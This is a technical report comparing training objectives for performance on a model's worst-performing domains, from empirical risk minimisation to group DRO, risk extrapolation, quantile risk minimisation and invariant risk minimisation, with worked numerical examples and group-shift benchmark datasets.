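# Equalised and quantile risk minimisation: training objectives for the worst-performing domains

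## How a model's errors spread over domains, and five ways to train against them

In machine learning, a domain (or *environment*, in some papers) is a source or setting of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera site or one collection of text. Developers often train a model on data from several domains, and the model rarely does equally well in all of them. Standard training lowers the average error, so a good average can hide a very bad result in one domain. The alternatives lower a different quantity, such as the error in the worst domain, the differences between domains, or a chosen percentile of the errors.

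*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels in photographs from two countries, each of which is a domain. In the first country, 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in the second, 90% do. If the camels stand on sand in the same proportions, a classifier could ignore the animals, call every green picture a cow and every beige one a camel, and be wrong on only 20% of the pictures from the first country and 10% from the second. In a third country, where the cows are on beaches and the camels are in green pasture, it would be wrong nearly every time.

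The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes from domain to domain. The move to the third country is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, distinguish covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right label for a given input does not (such as when more photographs are taken at dusk), from concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes. Cows on the beach are concept shift for a classifier that uses only the background, because the relation between background and label has changed.

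A model's domain risk is its expected loss within one domain. For a model $f$ and a domain $e$ whose examples $(x,y)$ follow the distribution $P_e$,

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ scores each prediction. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the domain risk is simply the error rate, so the background classifier has risks of 0.2 and 0.1. The losses that people use to train neural networks mostly punish confident mistakes harder than that, and with them a risk can exceed 1.

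Suppose the domains are drawn at random from a larger population, as hospitals might be from a list of all the hospitals in a country. A fixed model's risk is then a random number, with one value for each domain drawn, and the distribution of that number is called the model's risk distribution. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) builds its method around this distribution, partly because it is much simpler than the domains. Hospitals differ in scanners, patients, paperwork and much else that nobody could describe in full, but the risk distribution describes only how a single number varies between them.

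### Bad domains in training, and bad domains still to come

The "worst domain" can mean the worst of the training domains, $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R_e(f)$, or the worst of all domains the model might encounter, $\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R_e(f)$. We can estimate the first from the training data, but the second covers domains that nobody has sampled. Arjovsky and colleagues define this larger set very broadly, including even a hypothetical world with the Sun switched off.

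These two goals can rank the same models in opposite orders. A second classifier for the cow-and-camel task might use the animal's shape and err on 25% of pictures in every country, because many of them are blurred. In the worst training country, the background classifier does better, with 20% errors. On the beach it is useless, while the shape classifier still errs on 25%. Putting more weight on the worst training country would not reveal this. The only warning in the training data is that the background classifier's risk differs between the two countries, while the shape classifier's does not.

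No method can guarantee anything about unseen domains without some restriction on how domains may differ, so every method assumes something about how new domains resemble the old. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that future data will be some mixture of groups known at training time. (A group is a known subset of the data, such as cows on sand, and can be treated as a domain.) The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks and cannot exceed the largest of them, so under this assumption minimising the largest group risk also minimises the worst possible risk on future data. Krueger and colleagues assume that future shifts go in the directions in which the training domains already differ, but may go further. Eastwood and colleagues treat training and test domains as independent draws from the same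 population, so a kind of domain too rare to appear in training is also unlikely in use. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that some relation between inputs and label holds in every domain, and that the training domains differ enough to reveal it.

### The objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard procedure. With $m$ training domains, $n_e$ examples in domain $e$ and $n$ examples in all, it solves

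$$\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\frac{n_e}{n}\,R_e(f).$$

In plain words: lower the average loss over all the training examples, whichever domain they come from. A hospital that supplies 90% of the scans gets 90% of the weight. (Strictly, the risks in this formula and the next two are estimates from the training examples.)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum,

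$$\min_f\ \max_{e}\ R_e(f),$$

that is, it lowers the risk of whichever training domain is worst. In practice the algorithm keeps moving weight towards the domains with the highest current loss.

Equalised risk minimisation lowers the average and also penalises differences between domains. The best-known version is V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, from Krueger and colleagues:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

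V-REx minimises the sum of the domains' risks plus $\beta$ times their variance. At $\beta=0$ it is the same as ERM, provided that the domains are equally large. As $\beta$ grows, the variance term comes to dominate, and training favours equal risks over a low total.

Quantile risk minimisation (QRM), which Eastwood and colleagues introduced, needs a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_f\ F_f^{-1}(\alpha),\qquad F_f^{-1}(\alpha)=\inf\big\{t:\Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

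QRM minimises $F_f^{-1}(\alpha)$, the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk distribution, which is the risk level that a share $\alpha$ of domains does not exceed. At $\alpha=1$ this is again the worst-case risk, ignoring domains that have probability zero. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median risk, which can differ from the mean.

The approach is attractive because $\alpha$ has a practical meaning. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that one might label data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals, train a model with the desired $\alpha$, and deploy it everywhere. They would expect the promised risk level to hold in roughly a share $\alpha$ of hospitals. They concede that real domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and service providers.

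The superquantile averages over the bad domains where the quantile only marks where they begin. It is the mean risk over the worst $(1-\alpha)$ share of domains, and training against it means solving

$$\min_f\ \min_t\ \Big\{t+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\max(R_e(f)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The formula gives an average over the bad domains because the $\alpha$-quantile is always a best choice of $t$, and the second term then adds the average amount by which errors on those domains exceed it. At $\alpha=0$, the superquantile is the plain average over all domains.

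Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, differs from the other methods. It looks for a representation of the data (a set of features computed from the input) such that the same classifier on top of those features is the best one in every training domain. It does not require the risks to be equal, or to be low in the worst domain. If one country's photographs are blurrier than another's, IRM allows a higher risk on the blurrier ones, as long as the same classifier is still the best one for both countries.

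### Two models, five domains

This example compares two models on five equally likely domains, each with the same amount of data. Model A has risks of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.3. Model B has a risk of 0.5 in all five. In every row below, the lower score is better.

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (mean risk) | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Group DRO (largest risk) | 1.3 | 0.5 | B |
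| V-REx with $\beta=10$ | 4.08 | 2.5 | B |
| QRM at $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | A |
| Superquantile at $\alpha=0.8$ | 1.3 | 0.5 | B |

IRM has no row because the five risks alone don't determine its result. That also depends on which features each model uses and whether the best classifier on top of them changes from domain to domain.

Which model V-REx picks depends on the variance weight $\beta$. Model A's risks sum to 2.0 and have a variance of 0.208 (dividing the sum of squared deviations by five), so its score is $2.0+0.208\beta$. Model B has no variance and scores 2.5 for any $\beta$. V-REx therefore picks A, as ERM does, when $\beta$ is below about 2.4, and B when it is above.

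A third model shows a danger in raising $\beta$ much higher. Let model C have a risk of 1.3 in all five domains. It is no better than A in any domain and far worse in four of them. But its V-REx score is 6.5, which beats A's once $\beta$ passes about 22. V-REx then favours levelling down, which makes the risks equal by raising the low ones without helping the worst-off domain. Group DRO scores A and C equally, since both have a maximum risk of 1.3. Neither objective would pick C if model B were also available, so the damage depends on whether training can find a model like B. Krueger and colleagues note that V-REx may raise the risk in the best domains, and argue that good performance after a shift can require this. They would be right in the cows and camels example, where the shape classifier does worse than the background classifier in both training countries.

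QRM picks A because four of the five domains have a risk of at most 0.3, so the 0.8-quantile is 0.3. The score would be the same whether the fifth domain's risk was 1.3 or 1,300. The superquantile at the same level is the average risk over the worst 20% of domains, which here is that one domain, so it increases whenever that domain's risk does.

Eastwood and colleagues first define the superquantile as the average of all risks at or above the quantile, and note that this assumes a continuous risk distribution. With only five separate values, that definition can give the wrong result. Two of model A's domains have risks at or above the quantile of 0.3, so it averages 0.3 and 1.3 to get 0.8, which is the average over the worst two fifths of the domains. The formula with the inner minimum gives the correct value of 1.3. Model B does better under both versions, but with few domains the two can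 differ greatly.

How the scores change with $\alpha$ matters as much as their values at $\alpha=0.8$. Model A's quantile stays at 0.3 or below for every $\alpha$ up to 0.8, then jumps to 1.3, so choosing $\alpha=0.81$ instead would have selected model B. Model A's superquantile rises continuously, from 0.4 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.8 at $\alpha=0.6$ and 1.3 at $\alpha=0.8$, and minimising the superquantile selects model B from $\alpha=0.25$ upwards.

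The superquantile is also closer to group DRO than its formula suggests. In an appendix, Eastwood and colleagues restate the known result that it equals the highest average risk obtainable by reweighting the domains, if no domain gets more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original weight. At $\alpha=0.8$ the cap is five, just enough to put all the weight on one domain out of five, so the two objectives give identical scores in the table. With a hundred equally likely domains, the same cap would spread the weight over at least twenty.

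Which behaviour is better depends on what the fifth domain is. If it is a camera with a cracked lens, no model will do well there, and B gives up accuracy on the four working cameras for an improvement it cannot achieve in practice. If it is a hospital, it is hard to defend a score that stays the same whether that domain is at 1.3 or 13.

### Names that mislead

"Equalised risk minimisation" is a descriptive term for methods whose main example is called risk extrapolation, or REx, in the literature. The name refers to extending the line that a model's error follows across domains. In the cow-and-camel task, the background classifier's error rises from 10% to 20% as the share of animals on their usual ground falls from 90% to 80%. Extending that line to a country where the share is 10% gives a predicted error of 90%. The shape classifier's line is flat at 25%, so its predicted error there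 is also 25%. When the training risks are equal, the line is flat, which gives the best protection against a larger shift of the same sort.

EQRM is the algorithm that carries out QRM on real data. It estimates the quantile by fitting a smooth curve to the risks of the training domains. The E stands for "empirical", as it does in ERM, not "equalised". The two words are easy to confuse here because Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, EQRM leads to equal risks across domains as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

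### Where the formulations come from

The average-case version is the oldest in domain generalisation, the field that trains on some domains to do well in others. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, studied how to label a new data set when the only labelled data come from several similar but distinct distributions, as happens when biological or technical conditions vary. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) treats each training distribution as a "training task" and the new distribution as one more task. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, distinguished domain generalisation, where no data from the target domain are available in training, from most earlier work on transfer between domains, which had assumed that such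 data were available.

Group DRO comes from robust optimisation, which picks the decision with the best worst case over a set of possibilities. Sagawa and colleagues note that a broad set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can produce overly pessimistic models that guard against implausible cases. Group DRO uses a much smaller set, the mixtures of known groups. QRM addresses excessive pessimism differently, borrowing from control theory the idea of a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than always. Research on fairness had treated equal risk across groups as a goal in itself, and Krueger and colleagues adopted it as a way to make models robust to distribution shift.

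The quantile and the superquantile come from finance, where the first is called value at risk and the second conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. The formulas are the same, with portfolio losses in place of domain risks, and so are the objections. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, fault value at risk for ignoring how severe a loss is once it occurs, the property that made QRM choose model A. They also show that several definitions of the tail average agree for continuous losses but differ for discrete ones, and that expected shortfall, properly defined, changes continuously with the chosen level. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the theory of CVaR for losses that can take discrete values, which matters because practitioners often work from a finite list of scenarios.

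The scenarios correspond to domains in this report. According to *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, value at risk computed from scenarios is neither convex nor smooth and has many local extrema, so a search can stop at a poor local solution. CVaR, or the superquantile, avoids this problem when the underlying losses are convex. A neural network's losses are not convex in its weights, so CVaR does not have this guarantee in deep learning.

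## A small regression problem solved under every objective

Eastwood and colleagues first tried quantile risk minimisation on a problem with only three variables. It is small enough to solve under every objective by hand, which makes it easy to see where the objectives part ways. The variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

The noise terms $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent with mean zero, and the task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. In a medical example, $Y$ could be the damage to a patient's lungs, $X_1$ the patient's smoking history, and $X_2$ the result of a test that measures the damage.

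In every domain, $N_1$ has variance 1 and $N_Y$ has variance 2. Only the variance of $N_2$, written $s$, differs between domains, as it would if some hospitals had better test equipment than others. The test result is therefore a spurious feature, because its relation to the damage changes from hospital to hospital, but it is still useful for prediction. In a hospital where $s$ is 0.5, a model that uses only the test has a risk of 0.5, and a model that uses only the smoking history has a risk of 2.

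### One formula for four objectives

A linear model predicts $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$. Substituting the equations above gives its error as

$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)N_1+(\beta_2-1)N_Y+\beta_2N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances, each times its squared coefficient:

$$(\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2+2(\beta_2-1)^2+\beta_2^2\,s.$$

The first term is the same in every domain and disappears when the two weights sum to one. Making it larger would raise every risk by the same amount, which helps under none of the objectives. So we can write $b$ for the weight on $X_2$ and $1-b$ for the weight on $X_1$, and the domain risk becomes

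$$R_s(b)=2(1-b)^2+b^2s.$$

At $b=0$ the model uses only the cause, and its risk is 2 in every domain. At $b=1$ it uses only the effect, and its risk is $s$.

For any fixed $b$ the risk is a straight line in $s$ whose slope, $b^2$, is never negative. The mean of the domain risks is therefore the risk at the mean of $s$, and the largest risk is the risk at the largest $s$. The same goes for the quantile and the superquantile. ERM (with equally large domains), QRM, the superquantile and group DRO all minimise

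$$2(1-b)^2+b^2S,$$

where $S$ is the mean, the $\alpha$-quantile, the superquantile or the maximum of $s$. Setting the derivative, $-4(1-b)+2bS$, to zero gives

$$b=\frac{2}{2+S}.$$

This is also the best $b$ for a single domain with noise $S$. In this problem, the four objectives therefore differ only in the noise level they tune the model for.

### Five hospitals

This example has five equally large domains, with $s$ equal to 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. These values and the results calculated from them below are this report's own. The mean of $s$ is 2, the 0.8-quantile is 3 and the maximum is 5. The last column gives the risk in a new domain with much worse equipment, where $s=20$.

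| Objective | $S$ | $b$ | Mean risk | Worst risk | Risk at $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 5.50 |
| QRM at $\alpha=0.8$ | 3 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 3.92 |
| Superquantile at $\alpha=0.6$ | 4 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.44 | 3.11 |
| Group DRO | 5 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.65 |
| Full equality | none | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Full equality requires exactly the same risk in all five domains. Only the $b^2s$ term in the risk formula varies between domains, so equality forces $b$ to zero.

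Going from ERM to group DRO lowers the worst risk by 0.32 and raises the mean by 0.18. QRM at 0.8 achieves about seven tenths of that improvement in the worst risk and raises the mean by less than a quarter as much. This result is partly luck, because QRM would still give $b=0.4$ if the fifth hospital's noise were 500 instead of 5, and the risk there would be about 81. ERM would give $b\approx0.02$, because the outlier would raise the mean of $s$ to 101, and the risk in that hospital would be 2.1.

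A lower $\alpha$ can be worse than no correction. At $\alpha=0.6$ the quantile of $s$ is 1, so QRM gives $b=0.67$, which puts more weight on the test than ERM does. The mean risk is 1.11, the same as for the superquantile at that level, but the worst risk is 2.44. The distribution of $s$ is skewed, with three good hospitals and two poor ones, so a quantile near the middle lies below the mean.

On the training domains alone, full equality is levelling down in its plainest form. Its risk of 2.00 in each hospital is higher than ERM's risk in any of them. What it offers in return is protection against hospitals unlike the five. The risk at weight $b$ exceeds 2 when $b^2(2+s)>4b$, and putting in $b=2/(2+S)$ turns this into

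$$s>2S+2.$$

So the causal predictor beats ERM when $s$ exceeds 6, QRM at 0.8 when $s$ exceeds 8, and group DRO only when $s$ exceeds 12. The noisiest training hospital has $s=5$. Whether equalising risk is worth the higher risk at the training hospitals depends on how likely a new hospital is to be more than twice as noisy as the noisiest of them. Five hospitals provide little evidence about that likelihood.

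### Weights on the domains

We can also compare the objectives by how much weight each gives to each domain. The superquantile caps these weights, which makes it a form of distributionally robust optimisation.

With $m$ equally likely domains, let the weights $w_e$ be non-negative and sum to one, with none above $1/((1-\alpha)m)$. Then for any number $t$,

$$\sum_e w_eR_e=t+\sum_e w_e(R_e-t)\ \le\ t+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)m}\sum_e\max(R_e-t,\,0).$$

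The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to the cap cannot decrease the sum. The minimum of the right-hand side over $t$ is the superquantile, so no permitted weighting gives an average risk above the superquantile. The weighting that reaches it gives the full cap to the worst domain, then to the next worst, and so on until the weight runs out. At $\alpha=0.6$ with five domains, the cap is one half, so the hospitals with $s=5$ and $s=3$ get half the weight each, which gives the $S=4$ in the table.

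All these weightings stay within the range of the training data, so $S$ cannot exceed 5. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues go beyond this range by allowing negative weights. Their minimax objective, MM-REx, is the largest weighted sum of the risks when the weights sum to one and each is at least a chosen minimum $\lambda_{\min}$. At the maximum, every domain except the worst gets weight $\lambda_{\min}$, and the worst gets the rest. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives group DRO, and as $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity the objective forces all the risks to be equal.

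In the five-hospital problem with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the worst hospital gets a weight of 5 and the other four get $-1$ each. That gives

$$S=5\times5-(0.5+0.5+1+3)=20,$$

and $b=2/22\approx0.09$. The result is the model one would fit to a hospital four times as noisy as any in training. Its risk at $s=20$ is 1.82, the lowest that any $b$ can achieve there and somewhat better than the causal predictor's 2.00. The mean risk on the five training hospitals is 1.67.

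This works so well because a hospital with $s=20$ could exist. In other problems, the model may be trained for a "domain" that could not exist, because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, negative weights on domains can imply negative probabilities for some examples.

### Mean plus a multiple of the spread

QRM can also go beyond the worst training domain, depending on how one estimates the quantile. Counting domains, as in the table, cannot give an $S$ above 5, but EQRM uses a smooth curve whose tail extends past the largest training risk.

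The simplest version assumes that the risks follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The $\alpha$-quantile of a Gaussian is its mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations, so the objective becomes

$$\min_f\ \hat\mu_f+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma_f.$$

Here $\hat\mu_f$ and $\hat\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's training risks, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. This quantile is 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, 0.84 at $\alpha=0.8$ and 2.33 at $\alpha=0.99$, and grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

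In the five-hospital problem the standard deviation of the risks is $b^2$ times that of $s$, which is about 1.97 (dividing by $m-1$, as the 2022 paper does). The formula for $b$ still applies, with

$$S=2+1.97\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=0.8$ this gives $S\approx3.7$, which is more cautious than the 3 obtained by counting. $S$ equals group DRO's 5 at an $\alpha$ of about 0.94 and reaches 6.6 at 0.99. Reducing $b$ to 0.1 takes $S=18$, which requires an $\alpha$ within about $2\times10^{-16}$ of 1. An $\alpha$ that close to 1 has no useful meaning as a share of hospitals and only sets how strongly to penalise unequal risks.

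Turned all the way, the dial gives full equality. The causal predictor scores exactly 2 under this objective, since its risks have no spread. The chosen model must score no worse, so $\hat\mu_f+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\hat\sigma_f\le2$, and therefore

$$\hat\sigma_f\le\frac{2-\hat\mu_f}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}.$$

The numerator is at most 2, so the spread must shrink to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove this for any set of models that contains one with equal, finite risks, provided the risks are bounded below. They prove a similar result for the more flexible curve that EQRM usually fits, under a condition on how its width is set.

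The V-REx objective looks much the same once we divide it by the number of domains:

$$\hat\mu_f+\frac{\beta}{m}\,\hat\sigma_f^2.$$

V-REx penalises the variance of the risks, whereas Gaussian QRM penalises their standard deviation. Eastwood and colleagues relate the two parameters by $\beta=m\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)/\hat\sigma_f$, which makes the two scores equal for a given model $f$, but the two objectives can still choose different models. For both to have their minimum at the same $f$, their slopes must match there. The derivative of $\hat\sigma^2$ is $2\hat\sigma$ times that of $\hat\sigma$, so the required $\beta$ is half as large. In both cases, the $\beta$ that corresponds to a given $\alpha$ depends on the model and increases as the model's risks come closer together.

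In practice, a variance penalty weakens as the risks approach equality. In the five-hospital problem, the variance of the risks is proportional to $b^4$. If the variance is computed by dividing by five, as in the earlier V-REx example, a $\beta$ of about 5 gives the same $b$ as QRM at 0.8 in the table, and a $\beta$ of about 30 gives the same $b$ as group DRO. Reducing $b$ to 0.1 takes a $\beta$ of about 1,300. V-REx reaches full equality only in the limit, so a developer who wants to come near it should expect to need very large penalties.

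The experiment by Eastwood and colleagues agrees with the hand calculation. They drew the noise level of $X_2$ from a log-normal distribution and used 1,000 domains with 200,000 samples in each. At each risk quantile they examined, the model trained with the matching $\alpha$ did best. As $\alpha$ approached 1, the weight on the cause approached 1 and the weight on the effect approached 0. With fewer domains, the estimated quantiles became less accurate. Because the noise level has no upper limit, any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the risk unbounded across domains, so only the causal predictor has a finite worst-case risk.

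### When the label itself is noisier in some places

Now suppose that every hospital has the same test equipment, with $s=1$, but that smoking history explains the damage better in some hospitals than in others. One hospital might serve patients with many other causes of lung damage. The variance of $N_Y$, written $v$, now changes from domain to domain, and the risk is

$$v(1-b)^2+b^2.$$

This is equal everywhere only when $b=1$. The rule that selected the cause in the first version of the problem now selects the effect and gives the cause no weight.

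IRM still selects $X_1$, the cause. The best weight on $X_1$ alone is 1 in every hospital, but the best weight on $X_2$ alone is $(1+v)/(2+v)$, which changes with $v$, as does the best combination of the two. A model built on $X_1$ is therefore the only useful one for which the same linear rule is best in every hospital. This was also true when the noise in $X_2$ varied, so IRM gives the same answer in both versions.

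Equalising risk across domains recovers the causal predictor only under domain homoskedasticity, meaning that the label is equally predictable from its causes in every domain. The causal predictor then has the same risk everywhere. Under domain heteroskedasticity, even the causal predictor's risk differs between domains, so penalising differences in risk pushes the model away from that predictor.

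Krueger and colleagues saw the effect in larger versions of this model, in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ each stand for several variables. They measured the mean squared error of the learned weights relative to the true causal ones. In one setting where the noise in the effects varied, the error for the non-causal variables was 0.001 for IRM and 0.008 for risk extrapolation. In the corresponding setting where the noise in $Y$ varied, it was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for risk extrapolation.

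Subtracting the variance of $Y$ in each domain from that domain's risk before comparing domains did not fix the method, and it made the results worse in the settings where the uncorrected method had worked. One likely reason is that a model that always predicts zero has a risk equal to the variance of $Y$, so the subtraction makes its risks equal across domains even though it has learned nothing.

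These results are not enough to conclude that IRM is right here and equal risk wrong. In the next table it is now $v$ that takes the same five values as before, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. The last two columns are new domains, one where smoking explains the damage much less well ($v=20$, $s=1$) and one where the test is much less reliable ($v=2$, $s=20$).

| Objective | $b$ | Mean risk | Worst risk | New domain, $v=20$ | New domain, $s=20$ |
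|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 9.11 |
| Group DRO | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 13.94 |
| Full equality ($X_2$ only) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| IRM ($X_1$ only) | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 | 2.00 |

For a hospital that wants to know how damaged a patient's lungs are, IRM's model is the worst choice in the first three risk columns. It ignores a good test because the result is an effect of the damage, not a cause. The risk of IRM's model grows without limit as $v$ grows, while the risk of the model based on the test stays at 1. Eastwood and colleagues likewise say that it is better to look for an invariant function when the goal is to recover the causes, and for invariant risks when the goal is stable performance in new domains.

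Someone deciding whether to discourage smoking needs the first kind of answer. Changing $X_2$ does not affect $Y$, so they cannot use a model that relies on the test to predict what would happen if people smoked less. IRM's answer is also better for prediction if the test may deteriorate, as the last column shows. But in that column, the training data contained no sign that the test might deteriorate, because it was equally reliable in all five hospitals.

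If both noise levels vary, generally no model has equal risks unless $v$ and $s$ offset each other exactly. When no such model exists, a penalty such as V-REx yields a compromise.

When only the variance of $X_1$ differs between domains, the risks are equal exactly when the two weights sum to one. Under that constraint, the risk formula given by Eastwood and colleagues has its minimum at $b=v/(v+s)$, where $v$ and $s$ are the variances of $N_Y$ and $N_2$. This solution uses both features, exactly as ERM does. Eastwood and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the lowest equal risk belongs to the cause alone when $N_Y$ has the smaller variance, and to the effect alone when $N_2$ does. If hospitals differ only in how much their patients smoke, their data provide no evidence that the test is unreliable, and equalising their risks does not remove the test from the model.

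### When equal risk is enough to find the causes

Both papers prove that, under certain conditions, a model with equal risks across domains must be the causal one, so there is reason to hope that a penalty using only a single number per domain could separate real causes from spurious features.

Krueger and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that the inputs include all the direct causes of $Y$. The second is that the domains differ through interventions on the inputs, which change how an input comes about but not how $Y$ depends on its causes. The third is that $Y$ is equally predictable at every value of the inputs. This is stronger than domain homoskedasticity, and it ensures that $Y$ is equally hard to predict in domains with different mixes of inputs.

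Their first theorem concerns linear models with normally distributed noise and squared error. Suppose that for every input there are three domains in which that input is fixed at three different constants. Then, among the models whose risks are exactly equal in all domains, the one with the lowest risk has the true causal weights.

The argument is easy to follow in the three-variable problem. Fix $X_2$ at a constant $c$, which cuts its link to $Y$. The risk becomes

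$$(\beta_1-1)^2+2+\beta_2^2c^2,$$

and this changes with the size of $c$ unless $\beta_2$ is zero. In a larger model the risk is still a quadratic function of the constant, with a linear term as well. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so a wrong weight might escape notice at two values of the constant but not at three. Earlier work on finding causes through invariance had required the whole distribution of prediction errors to match across domains, whereas here equal averages are enough.

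The second theorem is not restricted to linear models and applies to any causal model, with any loss that is minimised only by predicting the true probabilities. But it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, which is an uncountably infinite set of domains. Krueger and colleagues offer the result only as insight into the principle.

Eastwood and colleagues return to the linear case and ask for much less. They assume that $Y=\beta^\top X+N$ with all of $X$ observed, that the candidate models are linear, that the loss is squared error, and that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain (domain homoskedasticity). The remaining condition concerns the ways in which a model could be wrong. If $\delta$ is the difference between the true weights and the model's, the model's risk in domain $e$ exceeds the causal predictor's by

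$$\delta^\top\mathrm{Cov}_e(X,X)\,\delta+2\,\delta^\top\mathrm{Cov}_e(X,N).$$

This can be negative because effects of $Y$ carry information about the noise $N$. The condition is that no nonzero $\delta$ makes the expression both equal across all domains and at most zero. In other words, no other model can have risk that is both as even across domains as the causal predictor's and at least as low. For the five hospitals with varying test equipment, the excess is $b^2(2+s)-4b$, which depends on $s$ unless $b=0$, so the condition holds.

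This result requires fewer domains than the earlier theorem. It is enough to have a baseline domain and, for each effect of $Y$, one domain in which that effect is fixed or shifted by a constant. The other inputs need no intervention, but they must vary enough, and independently enough, for their influences to be separated, as in ordinary regression. Together with the limit derived above, this implies that EQRM recovers the causal weights as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

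Most of these assumptions are hard to meet outside a constructed example. Domain homoskedasticity is probably the easiest to violate. Hospitals differ in who their patients are and in how carefully staff record diagnoses, so labels will be harder to predict at some hospitals than at others, even with perfect knowledge of the causes. IRM requires only that the average of $Y$, given its causes, stays the same across domains, which can hold even when the noise differs.

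The requirement on the effects is nearly as hard to meet. Developers usually take whatever domains they can get, and some spurious features may not vary among them. If all five hospitals had bought the same test, we could not learn from the data what happens when the test changes. The theorems also assume exact risks, so they don't cover the usual situation with few samples. Eastwood and colleagues note that only approximate versions can hold with finite data from each domain.

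Images pose a further obstacle because their pixels do not cause the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, treat an image as the product of two hidden sets of factors. The core factors, such as the shape of the animal, determine the label, and the others, such as the background, do not. They prove that a model does as well as possible in a new domain if three conditions hold: its predictions do not change when only the non-core factors change, it has the lowest possible loss in the training domain, and the new domain contains no core factors that were absent from training. The proof assumes that the factors produce images and labels in the same way in every domain. It also assumes that the model already ignores the non-core factors, so it does not guarantee that equalising a neural network's risks would produce such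 a model.

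## Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI: training for the worst group

In the regression problem, every model had some risk in every hospital, so each objective involved a trade-off between hospitals. A large neural network can often fit every training example, which removes the trade-off on the training data. Sagawa and colleagues encountered this in 2019 when they applied group DRO to image and text classifiers. Much of the later work on worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, deals with the consequences.

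### Three datasets with a known shortcut

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI each have a label to predict and an attribute that is spuriously correlated with that label. Each combination of label and attribute is a group.

Waterbirds is similar to the cow-and-camel example. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background, so a classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the images.

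CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. The spurious feature is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier that never labels a man blond is correct for about 98% of the men.

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers often used a negation to write a contradiction, and the spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with one of these words and 30% of the other pairs.

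| Dataset | Training examples | Largest group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Landbirds on land, 3,498 | Waterbirds on land, 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Dark-haired women, 71,629 | Blond men, 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Entailment, no negation, 67,376 | Entailment with negation, 1,521 |

Waterbirds has two more groups, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water. CelebA has four groups in all and MultiNLI six.

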